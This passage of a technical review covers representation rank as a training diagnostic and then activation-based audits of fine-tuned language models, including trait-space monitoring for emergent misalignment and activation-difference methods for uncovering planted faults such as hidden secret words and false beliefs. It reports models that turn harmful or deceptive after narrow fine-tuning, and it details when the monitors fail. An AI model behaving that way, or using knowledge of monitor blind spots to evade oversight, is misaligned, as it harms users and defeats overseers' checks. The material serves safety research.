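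In a smaller experiment in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy trained encoders for handwritten digits with four self-supervised methods and chose among them using only the history of the gradient norm, not activations. The chosen encoder's accuracy was on average 0.41 percentage points below that of the best available. A measure of how much the features varied between images ranked the full set of encoders slightly better, so the activations held some extra information.

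### Shrinking features in reinforcement learning

Researchers have also studied rank in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards for its actions. The training data change as the agent's behaviour changes, and many methods also train the network on targets that it computes itself. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2021 that the features of such networks lost rank during training on Atari games, and that this loss tended to accompany worse play. They measured rank as the number of singular values, counted from the largest, needed to reach 99% of their sum.

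In 2022 Gulcehre and colleagues studied agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded games. They found that representation rank was associated with performance only under restricted conditions, and that the association disappeared when they varied the training settings more widely.

Other researchers counted inactive neurons instead. Sokar and colleagues gave each neuron $i$ in a layer of $H$ neurons the score

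$$s_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac1H\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|},$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the neuron's activation on input $x$. They called a neuron dormant if its score fell below a small threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, a neuron is dormant if its average activation is less than a tenth of the layer's average. In their 2023 study, the share of dormant neurons grew as Atari agents trained, and periodically giving those neurons fresh weights improved play.

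Dohare and colleagues showed in 2023 that a network can lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things, when trained on a long series of tasks. Each task was to distinguish two classes of ImageNet pictures. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the accuracy of a linear model. As the network lost plasticity, more of its neurons became inactive, its weights grew, and the rank of its features decreased.

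In 2024 Moalla and colleagues extended these findings to proximal policy optimisation, a method that limits how much the agent's behaviour can change in each update. They trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots, and found that feature rank fell before performance collapsed. They argue that when different situations have nearly the same representation, an update meant for one also changes the agent's behaviour in the others, so the limit stops working. Adding a loss term that kept the features from changing too fast reduced the collapses. This is better evidence that rank matters than a correlation would be, although the term may also help in ways unrelated to rank.

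### Reinforcement learning of language models

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that language models' feature vectors often point in similar directions during reinforcement learning after pretraining, and likens this to rank collapse. It argues that strong similarity makes updates raise the model's confidence in whatever it has just sampled, which would make its answers less varied.

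Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested rank most directly in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to operate web pages, for example by clicking and typing. The training method, GRPO, samples several attempts at each task and reinforces those that beat the group's average. Before reinforcement learning, the model had already learned from examples and completed 49.1% of the test tasks.

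At a learning rate of 0.00001, the agent's success rate fell to 33.3%, and the effective rank of a late layer fell from about nine to nearly one. At twice that learning rate, the agent failed every task, yet the layer's effective rank was at least as high as before training. Checking for low rank would therefore have detected the partial failure but missed the complete one.

Gan and colleagues then restored parts of the damaged agent's weights to their original values. On a subset of tasks of medium difficulty, restoring either the attention blocks or the feed-forward blocks raised success from 11% to 37% or 40%, roughly the level before training. Restoring the embeddings, which had changed the most, raised it only to about 14%. These results show where the damage was, but they don't show that the low rank caused it, because restoring a block changes far more than its rank. Restoring any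 single group of weights failed to repair the agent that had failed every task.

In the model with 8 billion parameters, the connection between rank and behaviour was even weaker. At the learning rates that had damaged the smaller model, the late layer's rank fell to about two, but the model's top choice for the next token stayed the same in 78% to 95% of cases. Gan and colleagues conclude that the larger model's rank can fall without changing its predictions. That is probably too strong, since an agent produces many tokens in each task and a few changed tokens can make it fail.

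### Rank during ordinary training

Rank also rises and falls during successful pretraining. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal et al., 2025) measured it in checkpoints of the Pythia and OLMo-2 families. The paper computed effective rank from the covariance eigenvalues of the final layer's vectors for the last token of each text.

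They found that the rank changed in three phases during training. While the learning rate warmed up, the rank fell quickly and the models produced repetitive text. The rank then grew two- to threefold, and the models' predictions matched the frequencies of short phrases in the training data more closely. Later the rank fell again while scores on factual questions kept improving. The training loss declined almost steadily throughout, so the drop in rank during the last phase was a sign of normal progress.

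The phases may not appear in every run. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu and colleagues saw similar phases in small-batch runs, but how clearly they appeared depended heavily on how the measurements were aligned.

Li and colleagues also tested which directions a model needs to answer four-option science questions. When they removed the ten directions with the most variance from the final representation of OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 15.5%, worse than guessing. Five other models gave similar results. Measures such as stable rank and the participation ratio depend mostly on the leading directions, so they may largely describe a part of the representation that the model can do without.

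After pretraining, whether a representation's rank rises or falls depends on the training method. Li and colleagues report that training on example answers or human preferences raised the rank. This improved performance on material like the training data but made the models less robust on other material. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers lowered the rank. It improved the rewarded behaviour but made the models' answers less diverse. Since each method had a benefit and a drawback, neither a rise nor a fall in rank was in itself a sign of quality.

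### The 108-model study

Kulkarni and colleagues ran the broadest controlled test in language models. They mainly measured the effective rank of the output weight matrix, which turns the final representation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. They expressed it as a share of the largest possible value, so 100% means all directions contribute equally.

They trained models of six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters excluding embeddings, with 18 runs listed at each size. Starting from a common recipe, each of five sets of runs varied the batch size, the weight decay, the learning rate, how far the learning rate fell by the end, or the amount of training text. The batch size ranged from 32 to 512, weight decay from 0.01 to 0.5, and training text from 8 to 128 billion tokens. The common recipe appears in several sets, so there are fewer distinct recipes than runs.

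Models with a higher-rank output matrix usually had a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, rank varied from 40% to 80%. Among the smallest models with a loss near 6.5, it varied from 10% to 80%. The models with the highest loss did not have the lowest rank. Several models with high rank did poorly because they had trained on little text in large batches, and so for few steps.

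The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare the order of the models on two measures and range from −1 to 1. A negative value means models with a higher representation rank tended to have a lower loss. The controlled columns give the correlations after removing the effects of model size and all the training settings.

| Loss measured on | Output matrix | Output matrix, controlled | Final-layer activations | Final-layer activations, controlled |
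|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text like the training data | −0.70 | −0.13 | 0.77 | −0.12 |
| Unfamiliar text (program code) | −0.67 | −0.13 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Text like the training data, after quantisation | −0.69 | −0.21 | 0.73 | −0.07 |
| Mathematics, after fine-tuning on it | −0.64 | −0.18 | 0.91 | −0.31 |
| Text like the training data, after fine-tuning on Python | −0.59 | −0.18 | 0.81 | 0.02 |

Only two of the controlled correlations, −0.21 and −0.31, are statistically significant, so a model's rank adds very little if you already know how the model was trained. Someone who has downloaded a model with no training details might still learn something from its rank, given the correlation of −0.70, but could also measure the loss directly.

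Loss before fine-tuning correlated strongly with loss on unfamiliar text, but neither it nor rank reliably predicted how well a model would learn Python code when fine-tuned. Rank was also only weakly related to forgetting. After fine-tuning, all the models had similar losses on text like their original training data, though the models with the lowest rank, which were trained with the weakest weight decay, tended to do best.

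Rank predicted quality most clearly after quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision. Among the smallest models, those with a lower-rank output matrix had higher loss after quantisation. Some models with weak weight decay had a good loss before quantisation despite an extremely low rank, but a much worse loss afterwards. The pattern was weaker at 28 million parameters and inconsistent at 75 million.

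### Final-layer activations

Kulkarni and colleagues analysed activations separately, using the final layer's vector for the last token of each text. The effective rank of these vectors varied much less between recipes than that of the output matrix. The two ranks were hardly related, so a result about one should not be applied to the other.

The correlations for activations even have the opposite sign, so higher rank goes with higher loss. Most of this seems to come from model size. If rank is measured as a share of the available channels, a small model with 64 channels can fill a larger share than a model with 768, and small models have higher losses. When Kulkarni and colleagues removed a linear effect of model size and amount of training text, the correlation with loss on familiar text fell from 0.77 to −0.01. Correcting with a scaling law instead left it at 0.73, but controlling for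 every setting lowered it to −0.12.

They also tried to predict each loss from model size, computing power and amount of text, then added the rank of the activations. Adding the rank explained an extra 7% of the variation in loss after fine-tuning on Python, 3% after fine-tuning on mathematics, and less than 1% in the other tests.

These results cover only small models and one position in the final layer. They leave open whether another layer, or an average over all tokens, would do better.

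### Pythia-14M and OLMo-14M

Earlier work blamed low rank for the rise in loss near the end of training in the smallest Pythia models. In Pythia-14M, this rise coincides with a sharp fall in the rank of the output matrix, but both changes may have a common cause.

Kulkarni and colleagues therefore trained OLMo-14M with the same configuration as Pythia, except for one difference in architecture. Pythia's attention and feed-forward blocks process the same input in parallel, whereas OLMo's feed-forward block uses the output of attention. OLMo-14M's loss did not worsen, and its rank did not collapse.

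A second version of OLMo-14M, trained on only 8 billion tokens in batches of 32, ended up with a much lower rank, but its loss did not rise. Low rank is therefore not enough to make loss rise. Rank fell gradually in this model and abruptly in Pythia-14M, so the speed of the fall may be more informative than the level.

The comparison does not show what went wrong in Pythia-14M. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect that its parallel design is the cause, and note that its output matrix also had a much larger leading singular value. Testing whether the design is responsible would require training each design several times with different random seeds.

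### How training settings change rank and loss together

The output matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Kulkarni and colleagues draw on earlier research to suggest likely reasons why batch size and weight decay affect the matrix's rank. They suggest that small batches lower the rank because common tokens dominate the gradient and repeatedly push many rows in similar directions. Large batches include more rare tokens, which probably help keep the rows distinct. Weight decay probably raises the rank by restraining directions that would otherwise grow to dominate.

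Neither setting affects the loss in the same simple way:

| Change | Rank of output matrix | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises, mainly in small models | Falls, then rises |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Rises in the smallest models, falls in larger ones up to a point |
| Higher learning rate | Changes little | Tends to fall in small models and rise in larger ones |
| Higher learning rate at the end of training | Rises | Rises |
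| More training text, in larger batches | Rises | Falls |

Suppose a model trains best with a batch size of 128, and its representation rank rises with batch size. Loss then falls as rank rises across batches of 32, 64 and 128, but rises with rank across 128, 256 and 512, where the model with the highest rank is the worst. A study of only one of these ranges would find a strong correlation that reverses in the other. This may also be why the link between rank and performance in reinforcement learning disappeared in wider sweeps.

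The effects in the first and last rows of the table are also hard to separate. Kulkarni and colleagues used larger batches when training on more text, to limit the number of training steps, so some of the rise in rank that they attribute to more text may come from batch size.

Sharing one matrix between the model's input and output had a similarly mixed effect. In the 4-million-parameter model, it raised the rank from 49% to 56% but worsened the loss from 6.68 to 6.78. In the 75-million-parameter model, it raised the rank from 85% to 88% and improved the loss from 4.62 to 4.59.

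### The spectra of feed-forward layers

Activations inside feed-forward blocks seem at first to predict quality much better. In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen trained GPT-2 models with eight feed-forward widths. Within each run, validation loss fell as the participation ratio of the activations before the nonlinear function rose, with a correlation of at least 0.97 in absolute value. They suggest using such measures to monitor training and to choose between designs after short trial runs.

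A correlation between representation rank and loss within one training run is weak evidence that rank predicts a model's quality. Loss falls through most of training, so any quantity that rises steadily over the same period will correlate strongly with it, even if the two are unrelated. A better test would check whether rank departs from its usual rise before loss departs from its usual fall.

Jha and Reagen also compared the finished models across the eight widths. Models with a higher participation ratio after the nonlinear function tended to have lower perplexity, with correlations from −0.89 to −1.00 in four versions of GPT-2. But width alone could explain this correlation, because wider layers have more directions to count and more parameters to learn with.

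Their results for models without normalisation include a counterexample, in which about three times as many active directions went with a slightly worse model. They constrained the feed-forward weights of one such model in three ways. Limiting each weight matrix's largest singular value gave a participation ratio of about 200 and the best perplexity of the three, 3.000. Fixing the length of the weight vectors gave a ratio above 600 and the worst perplexity, 3.122.

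The result can also depend on where in the block the measurement is taken. In ReLU models without normalisation, spectral entropy (the logarithm of effective rank) had almost no correlation with perplexity when measured before ReLU (0.03), but a strong negative correlation when measured after it (−0.99). A monitor that recorded only the input to ReLU would have missed the strong correlation.

Whether rank predicts quality also depends on the layer. When Jha and Reagen compared three optimisers, perplexity followed the participation ratio in the middle layers. In the early layers, the Dion optimiser produced the highest ratios but not the best model. There may be good reasons to focus on the middle layers, but an engineer would have to choose them before seeing the results.

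Different measures of rank also respond differently to width. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen fitted power laws to Llama-style models with 70 to 250 million parameters. Their exponents imply that doubling the feed-forward width multiplies effective rank by about 1.8 to 2.1, but the participation ratio by only about 1.3 to 1.5. Most of the added directions hold little variance, so they raise effective rank much more than the participation ratio. Because the participation ratio grows more slowly than the width, it falls as a share of the width. A comparison of two models with different widths could therefore give opposite results depending on whether it uses the participation ratio itself or its share of the width.

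### Forecasting training efficiency

Liu and colleagues give the strongest evidence that activations can help predict how training will go. They asked which batch size lets a model reach a given loss with the least training text. For each design, they measured the activation spectrum early in runs with several batch sizes.

Their statistic is the power-law exponent of the spectrum, fitted only to a range of weaker eigenvalues (the 100th to the 200th in 12-layer models), so it ignores the leading directions. A smaller exponent means that variance falls off more slowly. For example, the 200th direction has 50% of the variance of the 100th when the exponent is 1.0 and 57% when it is 0.8.

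Runs with smaller exponents generally needed less text to reach the target loss. Within each 12-layer design, the average Spearman correlation between the early exponent and the total text needed was 0.97. It was 0.95 in models with 36 or 48 layers, the largest of which had 3.57 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model of training. In this model, the leading directions represent features the network has already learned, and the weaker ones represent features it has yet to learn. If two runs have made the same progress so far, the one whose spectrum falls off more slowly will learn the remaining features sooner. They prove this for the simplified model and observe the same relationship in a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic, where the exponent already ranked the batch sizes perfectly after about 20% of training.

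This does not contradict the study of 108 models. Kulkarni and colleagues asked which model was better across many recipes, while Liu and colleagues varied the batch size within one design and asked which run would be more efficient. Liu and colleagues also tuned the learning rate for each batch size. Kulkarni and colleagues kept it fixed, which they suspect made their large-batch results worse.

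The forecast has practical limits. Each 36-layer design had at most four batch sizes, and four runs would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in 24. The forecast also needs a different range of eigenvalues as models grow, using the 200th to 400th at 36 layers and the 400th to 800th at 48. In the 36-layer models, the deepest measured layer gave the best forecasts, while early and middle layers gave weak or inconsistent ones.

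The exponent also has no meaning for a single run. To compare designs, Liu and colleagues rescaled the exponents within each design from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), which requires runs at several batch sizes. An engineer with those runs also has their early losses, so the exponent is worth computing only if it ranks the runs better than those losses do.

### When rank is informative

Rank has predicted quality most reliably in comparisons between runs that share a design, a dataset and a training method and differ in a single setting. The work on image models and the forecasts of Liu and colleagues both involved such comparisons. Even then, engineers need to measure the same layer at the same stage of training and know whether the setting itself shifts rank without improving the model, as a large batch can.

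A sudden fall in rank is a reason to investigate, as it was in Pythia-14M and the 4-billion-parameter web agent. A rank alarm should start only after the learning rate has warmed up, because rank normally falls during warmup. A stable rank does not show that a model works well, since the agent that failed every task had a stable rank.

Extreme collapse is easier to interpret, provided a massive activation isn't the only cause. If the rank is still close to 1 after engineers rescale the token vectors to equal length, and far below that of similar models at the same stage, the network can probably no longer distinguish its inputs. In most such cases, a language model's loss will already be high.

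The small models that had good loss until they were quantised are an exception, because the extremely low rank of their output matrices was an early sign that quantisation would damage them. Anyone planning to compress a small model trained with weak weight decay could check the rank first, although quantising a copy and measuring its loss would be a more direct test and would take little compute at that size.

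## Comparing a fine-tuned model with a trusted reference

Activation statistics that measure a model's health are a poor guide to whether it can be trusted. An auditor who suspects that fine-tuning has made a model harmful needs to compare its activations with those of the original model. Auditors can often do this for open models, because the original is usually public too.

### What subtraction removes

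Raw activations differ too much between models to reveal much about trust. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found that the length of the average activation vector varied about 80-fold among four models of similar size. But a fine-tuned model inherits most of these peculiarities from its original, including its massive activations. Running both models on the same text $x$ and subtracting removes what they share:

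$$\boldsymbol{\delta}(x)=\mathbf{h}^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)-\mathbf{h}^{\text{reference}}(x).$$

Suppose fine-tuning raises one channel's activation from 1,000 to 1,001 and another's from 1 to 2. The maximum activation rises by only 0.1%, but the difference vector shows a change of 1 in both channels and the direction of the change.

Subtraction does not separate harmful from harmless training, since both change activations. It also cancels any fault the two models share, so the reference has to be sound.

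### Seven trait directions

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. It barely shows in the training loss, and testing behaviour at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so Nghiem and colleagues looked for a signal in the activations that takes less compute to measure.

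They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait they wrote five instructions that express it and five that contradict it, such as "You have no safety constraints" for harmlessness. They paired every instruction with 30 questions and recorded the original model's activations at the last token of the input, in one layer. With $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_t^{+}$ and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_t^{-}$ as the averages over the two sets of 150 activations, the direction for trait $t$ is

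$$\mathbf{d}_t=\frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}_t^{+}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_t^{-}}{\lVert\bar{\mathbf{h}}_t^{+}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_t^{-}\rVert}.$$

These directions stay fixed during fine-tuning. At each checkpoint $k$, the monitor runs 115 neutral prompts through the model and averages the activations to get $\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{(k)}$. The prompts range from how neural networks learn to favourite kinds of music. The monitor then measures how far the average has moved along each direction since the start, as a share of the original average's length:

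$$\Delta_t^{(k)}=\frac{(\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{(k)}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{(0)})\cdot\mathbf{d}_t}{\lVert\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{(0)}\rVert}.$$

The seven results form the drift vector, and a regressor uses it to predict the rate of misaligned answers. In the main version, the regressor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

To train the regressor, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture with some harmful requests, and ordinary mathematics. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them. At each of 624 checkpoints, the model answered 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o scored the answers. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its usable answers were misaligned, which means at least five misaligned answers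 when all 72 are usable.

### How well the monitor worked

The test used three datasets that were not used to train the regressor: risky financial advice, subtly wrong professional advice, and number sequences with sinister associations. The 36 runs produced 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of these and raised five false alarms among the 251 safe ones. The table compares the monitor with regressors that used other inputs.

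| Input to the regressor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Main axis of trait drift only | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Total size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Seven directions of greatest change | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

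Seven style directions, such as formality and humour, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and random directions missed 43.9%. The choice of traits therefore mattered, but the total size of the change alone achieves an AUROC of 0.959, so it accounts for much of the danger signal.

The safe checkpoints were also easier to recognise than they might be in practice. Fine-tuning on the number sequences did not make any of the four models misaligned, and it barely changed their activations. These 12 runs were the only ones that stayed safe, and they produced 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints. All five false alarms came from the other 95, which belong to runs that later became dangerous.

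Trait drift mostly followed one axis, which explained 78.6% of the variation among the calibration runs. Movement along it meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. In Llama and Gemma, training on harmless mathematics and training on bad medical advice moved the model in almost the same direction but by different distances.

But distance alone can be misleading. Two Llama runs both ended about 0.49 along the main axis, but one gave 4.0% misaligned answers and the other 29.2%. Their seven-number profiles, which the full monitor uses, differed. This pair illustrates the problem but isn't an independent test, because the safer run used insecure code, which was in the calibration data.

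A separate experiment gives better evidence that the monitor responds to harmful content. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model on reckless answers about extreme sports, and separately on cautious answers to the same prompts. In Llama, the cautious version drifted 72% as far as the reckless one but produced no misaligned answers. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints and raised two false alarms among 216 safe ones. It did worst on Qwen, where it missed four of eight dangerous checkpoints. GPT-4o wrote the cautious answers, so differences in length or style may also have helped the monitor tell the two versions apart.

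The alarm came at the same checkpoint as the behavioural change in 16 of the 24 dangerous runs, and earlier in four. The average warning was 0.4 training steps, with checkpoints ten steps apart. The monitor can therefore substitute for a behavioural test and takes less compute, but it gives too little warning to serve as a forecast.

### What the monitor needs to learn first

Because the monitor learned from behavioural scores, it can't be a fully independent check on them. If the 72 questions miss some kind of harm, the regressor won't have been trained to detect it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the prompts. It also finds that, across eight models and thirteen datasets, deception rises more consistently than other harmful behaviours.

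Nghiem and colleagues checked for some of this dependence. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the same answers and classified the final checkpoints of all 36 runs the same way as GPT-4o. The monitor's alarms also agreed 96.4% of the time with a second behavioural test that used different prompts and a different scoring guide. The labels are therefore reasonably robust, at least for this kind of misalignment.

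The calibration data also need to include enough dangerous examples. When Nghiem and colleagues left bad medical advice out of calibration and tested on it, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint in Qwen and Gemma and 85% of those in Llama. The main test was easier because calibration included medical advice and both dangerous test datasets also consisted of bad advice. Dangerous examples of another kind can partly substitute for missing advice data. When they removed all the advice data from calibration and added the extreme sports data, the monitor missed 7.6% of the dangerous advice checkpoints.

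Other changes have similar effects:

| Change from the original setting | Dangerous checkpoints missed |
|---|---|
| Reworded trait instructions | 8.8% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights instead of LoRA | 21.7% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), calibrated on the smaller models | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion), calibrated on the smaller models | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion), calibrated on its own runs | 16.4% |
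| Fine-tuning from an already misaligned model | 100% |

With full fine-tuning, the AUROC was still 0.93, so the monitor ranked checkpoints well but its threshold was wrong. Drift built up over about 60 steps with LoRA but levelled off within ten with full fine-tuning. Recalibration could not restore a reliable alarm for the model that was already misaligned.

The trait names are also a poor guide to what has changed in a model. Using only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility led to the same decisions as using all seven traits, but the most informative traits differed between models. A large shift along the honesty direction does not mean that a model has become dishonest in particular.

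A laboratory that fine-tunes the same model many times could spread the work of calibration over its runs. Someone who has downloaded a single model can test for the same fault more directly with the 72 questions.

### Does emergent misalignment have a signature?

The monitor depends on misalignment changing activations in a recognisable way, and there is some evidence for this beyond the monitor itself. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier work that found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models and changed the models' behaviour by altering activations along those directions. It also identifies three places among the attention heads that several such models share, and reports that activations there are partly interchangeable between models.

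Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reach a more sceptical conclusion in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice, and tested whether misalignment began when the path of the LoRA weights turned suddenly, as earlier work had reported. They measured the turn at step $t$ as the cosine between two vectors, which run from the weights at that step to the weights five steps earlier and five steps later. A straight path gives −1 and a complete reversal gives 1.

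The paper reports a spike near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers and did not recur in later phases. The measure kept rising and falling whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The paper concludes that the evidence for stable internal signatures is limited.

This result doesn't directly contradict trait-space monitoring, because Rao and colleagues tracked weights and gradients, not activations, and many different changes to the weights can have the same effect on activations. They also studied only one model, the same one on which the uncalibrated trait monitor failed completely.

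A more serious problem is that a superficial property of the data can produce what looks like a lasting change in the model, and this could also mislead a monitor. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to cure the misaligned model, and it resisted becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

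Studies also disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two were more misaligned in both of two runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others were more misaligned in only one run. This fits Nghiem and colleagues' insecure-code run in which Llama stayed at 4%. Their smaller models became dangerous mainly when trained on harmful advice, so the type of data probably matters as much as size. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* finds no clear relationship between size and emergent misalignment among its eight models.

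Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment appears late. In the runs where it occurred, the models had learned 93% of the task on average by the last aligned checkpoint. A statistic that only tracks the amount of training will therefore tend to be high at that point. Nghiem and colleagues saw this problem in longer runs on harmless instructions, where an alarm based on the main axis alone flagged about 69% of checkpoints. Giving the alarm the step number and an additional harmless run for calibration removed nearly all of these false alarms.

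Some of the pattern may exist before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used the original model's activations on the test questions to predict how well aligned its answers would be after fine-tuning. A correlation between activations and later misalignment is therefore not enough to show that fine-tuning created the pattern.

Fine-tuning on harmful advice shifts activations in similar ways across several small models, and a calibrated monitor can recognise the shift. But no single size of shift indicates danger in every model, and other kinds of misalignment may shift activations differently.

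### What an alarm means when faults are rare

In the main test, 46% of checkpoints were dangerous. Misaligned models are probably much rarer in ordinary use, and this changes what an alarm means. If a share $p$ of checkpoints is dangerous, and the monitor catches a share $c$ of these and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the safe ones, then the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{pc}{pc+(1-p)f}.$$

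With $c=213/217$ and $f=5/251$, the monitor would give these results for 100,000 checkpoints:

| Dangerous checkpoints | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 45,500 | 1,070 | 98% |
| 1% | 982 | 1,972 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 1,990 | 5% |

If only one checkpoint in a thousand were dangerous, almost all of this monitor's alarms would be false, even though almost all are correct in the test. For half of them to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one safe checkpoint in a thousand, a twentieth of the measured false-alarm rate.

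The false-alarm rate is uncertain. Nghiem and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.4% to 4.4%, so at a prevalence of 1%, between 18% and 71% of alarms could be correct. The false-alarm rate might be even lower for runs that stay harmless, since none of the 12 in the main test set off an alarm. But 12 runs without a false alarm are compatible with a true rate of up to 22% of runs, even if the runs are fully independent. All 12 also used the same kind of data, which hardly changed the models.

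A monitor whose alarms are usually false can still save work if a reliable test follows each one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a laboratory would run the behavioural test on about 2,090 checkpoints instead of 100,000, and would miss two of the 100 dangerous ones. This works for emergent misalignment, which ordinary questions reveal, but it would not work for a backdoor with an unknown trigger, because the laboratory could not tell a false alarm from a real one.

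### Reading a model's training from random text

Trait-space monitoring covers only directions chosen in advance. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) instead tried to find out what a model had been fine-tuned on without knowing the subject beforehand. They ran the fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, recorded activations at a middle layer, and averaged the difference between the two models at each of the first five token positions.

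They interpreted these averages using Patchscope and steering. Patchscope inserts the average difference into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and records which words the model then assigns high probability. Steering adds a multiple of the difference to the activations as the model generates text. One Qwen model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. When Patchscope was applied to its average difference on random text, it produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering turned a joke about a barista into one about "cozy cat coffee".

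The study covered 33 planted-fault models, often called model organisms, built from seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had become misaligned after training on bad advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the model with a preference for cats. An auditing agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had been trained to do. A second language model graded its answers from 1 to 5. A 2 generally meant that the agent had identified the broad subject, and a 4 or higher meant that it had identified specific details.

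| Information available to the agent | Broad subject found | Specific details found |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The advantage is large, and the agent didn't always need the exact predecessor as its reference. On models fine-tuned on false facts, it did about as well with the base model from before chat tuning. The traces of narrow training were still readable among the changes from chat tuning.

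These percentages are not detection rates, because every model in the main comparison had a planted behaviour and the agent was asked to describe it, not to decide whether there was one. Minder and colleagues separately examined ordinary chat tuning and found little or no trace. This isn't a false-alarm rate, but it suggests that the method would not find a planted subject in every tuned model.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) provides a more direct check. It learns a shared set of features for two models and looks for those that differ. It found features that influenced the planted behaviour in all ten of its planted-fault models, and no such features when it compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The identical copies are an easy case because their activations are the same. A harmless fine-tuned model would be a harder and more useful test.

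### Why the trace appears

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cake baking, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, even at the start of an unrelated text. To test this, they removed the trace by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference $\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}$ with the original model's:

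$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}=P\,\mathbf{h}^{\text{reference}}+(I-P)\,\mathbf{h}^{\text{fine-tuned}},\qquad P=\frac{\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}^\top}{\lVert\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}\rVert^2}.$$

This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested. In the Qwen and Llama models it also lowered the loss on ordinary text, as expected from overfitting. The result for Gemma was unclear, because replacing its activations along almost any direction did some harm.

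If a constant subject causes the trace, varied training data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues added ordinary web text to 40,000 fine-tuning examples. One ordinary text for every ten examples was enough to greatly reduce the trace. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject. This was partly because the models, especially Llama, learned the false facts less well, but in the other models the added text weakened the facts less than the trace.

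*Diff Mining* (2026) attributes this weakness to the method's need for a strong signal. *Diff Mining* instead compares the two models' output scores, which lets it use small changes in the probabilities of unlikely words. Describing the activation differences in full sentences has not yet solved the problem. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that its descriptions can reveal secret words but do less well than Minder and colleagues' method on emergent misalignment.

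### Are planted faults realistic?

Real training data usually cover a mix of subjects, so a fault that arises from them would probably leave a fainter trace than one that a researcher plants with thousands of examples on a single subject. High success rates on planted faults may therefore depend more on how researchers plant them than on how well the detectors work.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested four techniques for reading activations on 61 models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven methods to train each quirk into models, and adjusted the training so that, with a few exceptions, models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The techniques still gave very different results depending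 on the training method.

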